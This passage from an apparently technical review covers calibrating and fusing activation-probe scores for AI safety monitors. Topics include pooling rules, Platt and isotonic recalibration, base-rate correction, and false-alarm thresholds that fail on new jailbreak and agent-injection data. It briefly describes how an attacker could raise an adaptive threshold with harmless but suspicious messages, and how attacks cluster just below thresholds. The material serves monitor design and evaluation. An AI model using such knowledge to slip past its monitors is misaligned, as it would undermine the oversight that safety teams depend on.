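Combining calibrated scores from several layers can produce an uncalibrated score. Suppose two calibrated probes are tested on data in which half the cases are unsafe. Each probe assigns an 80 per cent probability of being unsafe to four-fifths of the unsafe cases and one-fifth of the safe ones, and a 20 per cent probability to the rest. The table covers the cases where both probes give 80 per cent, at different levels of correlation between their outputs within each class.

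| Within-class correlation | Share of these cases that are unsafe | Average of the probabilities | Sum of the log-odds, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 80% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 80% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 80% | 94% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 94% |

Adding the probes' log-odds gives an overconfident probability unless the probes are independent, as in the earlier forty-layer example. If six equally good layers with ρ = 0.9 each give 60 per cent, the sum corresponds to 92 per cent, while the correct probability is 61 per cent.

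A weighted average of two or more differing calibrated forecasts, by contrast, is always uncalibrated and too close to the base rate, as Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts*.

A short calculation shows why. Code the outcome as 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. If a forecast p is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. For the average of two such forecasts, p₁ and p₂, the covariance with the outcome is the mean of the two variances. But the variance of the average is lower than that mean by

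Var(p₁ − p₂)/4

The covariance is therefore larger than the variance, so when the average rises by ten points, the share of unsafe cases tends to rise by more than ten. With independent probes in the example above, the unsafe share is 44 points above the base rate when the average is 30 points above it. The correction term is larger when the forecasts disagree more. Krüger proves a general version of this result, in which the pool's underconfidence depends on how much the forecasts disagree. Neighbouring layers rarely disagree much, so averaging them does little harm to calibration.

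Averaging can even help if the layers are overconfident. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) attributes part of the linear pool's success to the fact that pooling tends to make overconfident forecasts more cautious. Suppose the two probes give 95 and 5 per cent where they should give 80 and 20. When both give 95 per cent, the average is also 95 per cent. If the probes are independent, 94 per cent of such cases are unsafe, so the average is almost exactly right. If their correlation is 0.9, only 81 per cent are unsafe. The average therefore stays overconfident when overconfident layers nearly always agree.

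### The beta-transformed linear pool

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to pass the average through an adjustable curve:

p = B_{α,β}(Σ w_ℓ p_ℓ)

Here B_{α,β} is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input does. With α = β = 1 it is a straight line and leaves the linear pool unchanged. With α = β = 3 it is

B(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵

The curve turns averages of 20, 50 and 80 per cent into 5.8, 50 and 94.2 per cent. The correct values for the two independent probes are 5.9, 50 and 94.1 per cent, so the curve removes nearly all of the error.

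The curve has the same effect as extremizing, and unequal parameters can account for a low base rate. With α = 2 and β = 5, the neutral point is about 8 per cent, so the curve raises an average of 20 per cent to 34 per cent and lowers an average of 5 per cent to 3.3 per cent.

A developer estimates α, β and the weights together from labelled data. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that this pool is less widely used than the linear one. The beta curve can correct the overall degree of over- or underconfidence but not every pattern of error, according to Bassetti, Casarin and Ravazzolo in *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2016). By their account, the 2025 paper goes too far when it describes the pool's output as calibrated whenever the inputs are. Their method uses a mixture of several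 beta curves, which can approximate any continuous correction but takes more data to fit.

### Recalibrating after fusion

Developers can also recalibrate whatever score the fusion rule produces. The simplest methods work on S, the combined score on the log-odds scale.

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with S as its only input:

p = σ(aS + b)

The slope a corrects over- or underconfidence, and the constant b shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. Temperature scaling uses only a slope, 1/T, so p = σ(S/T). A temperature T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 50 per cent, and one below 1 pushes them away. T = 5.5 exactly corrects the summed log-odds of the six correlated layers above. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) chooses T by searching a grid for the value that makes the labels of held-out examples most probable.

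Isotonic regression allows any curve that never decreases. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups that are out of order. If four equally large groups have unsafe shares of 1, 4, 3 and 20 per cent in order of rising score, it merges the middle two and gives both 3.5 per cent. It can correct miscalibration that a logistic curve can't, but *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) warns that it introduces more variance. Merging also creates ties, which can change AUROC slightly and make it impossible to set a threshold between the merged cases, so developers should keep the original score for setting thresholds.

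With little data, Platt scaling can calibrate better than isotonic regression because it fits a simpler curve. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that judge whether medical statements are correct, in 16 combinations of language model and writing style. The mean ECE was 0.341 without recalibration, 0.234 after isotonic regression and 0.135 after Platt scaling. The paper suggests that isotonic regression overfitted. Even with Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations had an ECE above 0.05, a conventional limit for good calibration.

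Other probes are better calibrated from the start. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes its safety probes as reasonably well calibrated without any correction. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares probes with confidence signals taken from a model's output. The probes had Brier scores of about 0.20 before Platt scaling and improved only modestly with it. The output-based signals improved more because their calibration had been worse.

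If a developer doesn't calibrate each layer before combining the scores, the least calibrated layer can dominate. Suppose two equally good, independent layers should give log-odds of 1.5 and −1.0, which add up to 0.5. If the second layer's scores are three times too large, the sum becomes −1.5, and the case drops below others that it should outrank. Platt scaling after fusion can't undo this, because it doesn't change the order of the cases. *OPERA* (2026), a system that combines several expert models for biomedical images, calibrates each model before combining them so that its fusion weights apply to probabilities on the same scale.

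Calibrating the layers doesn't make the combined score calibrated, as the two-probe example showed. With a fixed rule such as a plain average, it makes sense to calibrate both before and after combining the scores. With stacking, a separate Platt step for each layer adds little, because the stacking weights can correct for any difference in scale. Logistic stacking also sets the overall slope and constant, so it already includes a kind of Platt scaling. A penalty on the weights tends to make its probabilities too moderate, which a final Platt step on fresh data can correct.

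*Integrating Unimodal and Vision-Language Representations in Latent Space* (2026) applied Platt scaling after fusion in a system that labels chest X-rays using features from different networks. The ECE was at most 0.014 for every design, and the two best designs had Brier scores of 0.0832 and 0.0836. In this system, the choice of fusion rule hardly affected calibration after Platt scaling, at least on data like the calibration data.

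For layers of one network, the closest result comes from *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026), which detects false answers using attention across layers and how much the activations change between neighbouring layers. Platt scaling lowered the detector's ECE from 0.142 to 0.031. But the paper's slope and constant, 1.24 and −0.12, would confine every probability to between 47 and 75 per cent. A well-calibrated score in that range would have a Brier score of at least about 0.19, and the paper reports 0.124, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

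### Correcting for the base rate

Probes trained on balanced data need a correction before their probabilities apply to traffic in which unsafe cases are rare. On the log-odds scale, it replaces the old base rate π_train with the new one, π_use:

new log-odds = old log-odds − ln(π_train/(1 − π_train)) + ln(π_use/(1 − π_use))

For balanced training data, the middle term is zero. If 1 in 10,000 cases in deployment is unsafe, the last term is ln(1/9,999) = −9.21, so the developer subtracts 9.21 from every score.

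| Probability on balanced data | Probability when 1 in 10,000 is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.1% |
| 99.99% | 50% |

Subtracting a constant from the log-odds leaves the ranking unchanged, but it makes the probability sensitive to small errors in extreme scores. For example, the correction turns log-odds of 9.21 on balanced data into a probability of 50 per cent. If those combined log-odds are 10 per cent too large, the true value is 8.37 and the probability should be 30 per cent. A balanced test set of a few thousand cases is too small to detect this error, because only about one in 10,000 cases with a true probability of 99.99 per cent is safe.

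The developer also has to know the new base rate. An estimate that is ten times too high adds 2.3 to every log-odds value. To find even ten unsafe cases in random traffic, the developer would have to label about 100,000 conversations.

The formula assumes that only the base rate differs between training and use, and that the distribution of scores within the safe cases, and within the unsafe cases, stays the same. This is often false. A training set may contain many safe chemistry questions chosen because they look suspicious, while most real traffic is nothing like them. New attacks can also score lower than those in the training set.

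A wrong base rate inside a fusion rule can harm calibration more than correlated errors do. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) combined evidence from language models on 200 cases, half of them positive. For one model, the raw probabilities had an ECE of 0.158. Combining the evidence with rules that included multiplying odds raised the ECE to 0.457, while a plain average of the same evidence gave 0.160. The paper attributes the increase to a prior that didn't match the data, and the figures support this. On balanced data, a rule that gave every case a probability near zero would have an ECE and a Brier score of about 0.5, close to the combined score's 0.457 and 0.451. Recalibration with a single parameter removed nearly all of the error.

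The correction isn't always possible without labels. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained probes to tell whether a video model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The probes' ECE was 0.10 to 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Temperature scaling can't repair decisions at a 50 per cent threshold, because dividing log-odds by T never changes their sign. Methods that estimate the new base rate from the share of cases flagged also fail here, because they rely on that threshold, which no longer works.

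Accuracy on the outside benchmark rose from 14 to 87 per cent with a threshold chosen on the new data. This is weak evidence that the probe could still tell the cases apart, because the same rise could occur if the old threshold gave nearly every case the rarer label and the new one gave nearly every case the more common label. The two accuracies would then add up to about 100 per cent, as they do here.

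### How uncertain is a threshold?

A developer can avoid these problems by setting the threshold directly on safe traffic, as described earlier, instead of relying on probabilities.

The false alarm rate is hard to estimate precisely when false alarms are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 safe cases score above the threshold, an observed rate of 0.1 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower end, the chance of seeing 10 or more false alarms would be only 2.5 per cent, which is also the chance of seeing 10 or fewer if it were at the upper end.

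| Safe cases | False alarms | 95 per cent interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at most 0.1 per cent, the developer can accept only four false alarms in 10,000, not ten. This stricter threshold will miss more attacks.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates the smallest sample that can certify a threshold with this confidence. A limit of 5 per cent requires 59 independent safe cases, because a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms in 59 cases. The same formula gives 2,995 cases for a limit of 0.1 per cent. One of the study's tests had only 23 independent safe cases, too few even for a limit of 10 per cent, so the monitor set no threshold.

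Fifty messages from one conversation don't count as fifty independent cases. The developer must also decide whether the false-positive limit applies to each message or to each conversation. If a monitor checks every message with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a conversation of fifty safe messages triggers a false alarm 4.9 per cent of the time if the errors are independent, and 0.1 per cent of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

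### Conformal guarantees

Flagging cases with a conformal p-value of 0.001 or less keeps the expected false-positive rate at or below 0.1 per cent. With 9,999 safe cases, this means flagging any new case that ranks in the top ten of the 10,000, counting the new case itself. The guarantee requires the safe cases, old and new, to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

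The developer must also fix the fusion rule without using those 9,999 cases. The guarantee doesn't cover recall, so it holds even for a useless score. It also applies only to the average false-positive rate over possible sets of safe cases, so sampling uncertainty remains. For about 95 per cent of such sets, the true rate would be between 0.05 and 0.17 per cent.

Exchangeability fails when the mix of traffic changes. Suppose there are 10 false alarms in 10,000 calibration cases, and 8 of them come from chemistry homework, which makes up 0.2 per cent of the cases. If homework's share rises to 1 per cent during exams, it produces 40 false alarms in 10,000 cases, and the total rate rises from 0.1 to 0.42 per cent.

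A weighted version of the method can correct for this. It weights each calibration case by how much more common that kind of case has become, so each homework conversation counts about five times, and the threshold rises until the weighted rate is back at 0.1 per cent. This works only if the developer knows or can estimate the weights, and if homework conversations still have the same distribution of scores as before. The new threshold also depends mainly on the 20 homework conversations in the calibration set, so it is much less certain than one would expect from a sample of 10,000. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of case that never appeared in the calibration set.

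An online version adjusts the threshold continually. For a target rate α and a step size η, the developer raises the threshold by η(1 − α) after each false alarm and lowers it by ηα after each safe case that passes. Adding up the steps over T safe cases gives

false-positive rate − α = (final threshold − starting threshold) / (ηT)

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't drift far outside that range, so the right-hand side shrinks as T grows. With η = 0.01 and a million safe cases, the rate is within about 0.01 percentage points of the target, however the traffic changes.

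This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the monitor could still raise many false alarms in one week or on one topic. The developer also needs to know which cases were safe. If the developer treats all traffic as safe, because almost all of it is, a wave of attacks would raise the threshold just when it should stay low. An attacker could also raise it deliberately by sending suspicious but harmless messages.

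### Fixed thresholds on new data

In recent tests, thresholds often failed to keep their intended false-positive rate on new data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors on four models. They set thresholds on 200 curated instructions and applied them to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages. The detectors included MTK, which tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours among 1,600 reference prompts change from layer to layer, and a linear probe on one layer.

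*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* applied its thresholds to new tasks in AgentDojo, a test of AI agents that read malicious instructions. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) used a probe related to memorized text and counted every position above its threshold, without knowing which were false positives.

| Detector | Intended rate | Rate on new data |
|---|---|---|
| MTK, many layers | 5% | 11.6% to 27.2% |
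| Linear probe, one layer | 5% | 12.4% to 19.8% |
| Monitors on AgentDojo | 10% | 18.7% to 20.0% |
| Memorization probe (all flags) | 10% | 3.8% to 12.7% |

Sampling error doesn't explain most of these gaps. With 200 calibration prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues would expect rates up to about 9 per cent by chance. MTK raised fewer false alarms when they calibrated it on equally small samples of real users' prompts. For AgentDojo, they calculate that a rate as high as 18.7 per cent would have a probability of 0.17 per cent if the new tasks had come from the same distribution.

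*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) found the same problem in robotics. A standard way of choosing thresholds met its false-positive target in 57 to 71 per cent of runs on familiar tasks, but in at most 21 per cent on unfamiliar ones. The paper's own method met its targets far more often, partly because it sets no threshold when the data can't support one.

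The design of the probe can matter more than the calibration method. Kramár and colleagues fixed each probe's threshold on validation data. The probes' false-positive rates were at most 1.9 per cent on short, ordinary prompts but ranged from 0 to 82 per cent on very long ones. The probe with the highest rate adds up the highest token scores from 20 scoring functions, so a prompt of nearly a million tokens creates many more chances for a false positive.

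Some thresholds transfer safely. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for three earlier systems, which used language-model classifiers without probes, with reference to a rate of 0.1 per cent on WildChat. On production traffic, the systems refused 0.036 to 0.073 per cent of requests. WildChat consists of real conversations, which may explain the better result. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that thresholds transferred better between two collections of real users' prompts than from curated instructions, though neither transfer was exact.

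Resetting the threshold on real traffic restores the false-positive rate but can reveal that the detector was weaker than it seemed. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated MTK on ToxicChat, its average recall over twelve kinds of attack fell from 97 to 57 per cent on Llama 2 and from 93 to 74 per cent on Llama 3. For one kind of attack on Llama 2, raising the false-positive rate from 5.4 to 7.6 per cent increased recall from 11 to 100 per cent. Nearly all those attacks scored in a narrow band just below the threshold, so a small error in setting it could determine whether the monitor caught them.

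Updating the model can have a similar effect. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) took a direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts in the base version of a Gemma 3 model and applied it to the version trained as an assistant. The transferred direction had an AUROC of 0.922 and a recall of 18 per cent at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, compared with 0.979 and 75 per cent for a direction fitted to the assistant version. The 18 per cent already assumes a threshold that gives the right false-positive rate on the new model, so the developer would have to refit the probe as well as adjust the threshold.

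None of these studies directly tests whether fusing layers makes calibration or thresholds more reliable on new data. MTK uses many layers, but it differs from the single-layer probe in almost every other respect. Badu reports no ECE on new data, and Cunningham and colleagues report refusal rates only for whole systems. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (2025) varied which layers it combined and found that combining the last few gave the lowest ECE, but it measured models' confidence in their own answers to maths problems. A direct test would keep the probes fixed, fuse them in several ways, and compare ECE and false-positive rates on traffic not used for fitting.

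Until someone runs that test, the earlier two-layer example with ρ = 0.9 gives some idea of what to expect. Each rule starts with a threshold that flags 0.1 per cent of safe cases. A new topic then raises the scores of safe cases by half a standard deviation at one layer or both.

| Rule | Both layers rise | Only the first rises | Only the second rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer alone | 0.48% | 0.48% | 0.10% |
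| Equal weights | 0.50% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| Fitted weights (0.65, −0.30) | 0.40% | 1.13% | 0.03% |

Equal weights limit the damage when only one layer changes, but not when both do. A shared rise would do even more harm if the layers were less correlated, because averaging would then remove more of the noise in the scores but none of the rise. With six layers and ρ = 0.5, the same half-point rise at every layer would increase the false-positive rate from 0.1 to about 0.75 per cent, compared with 0.48 per cent for a single layer.
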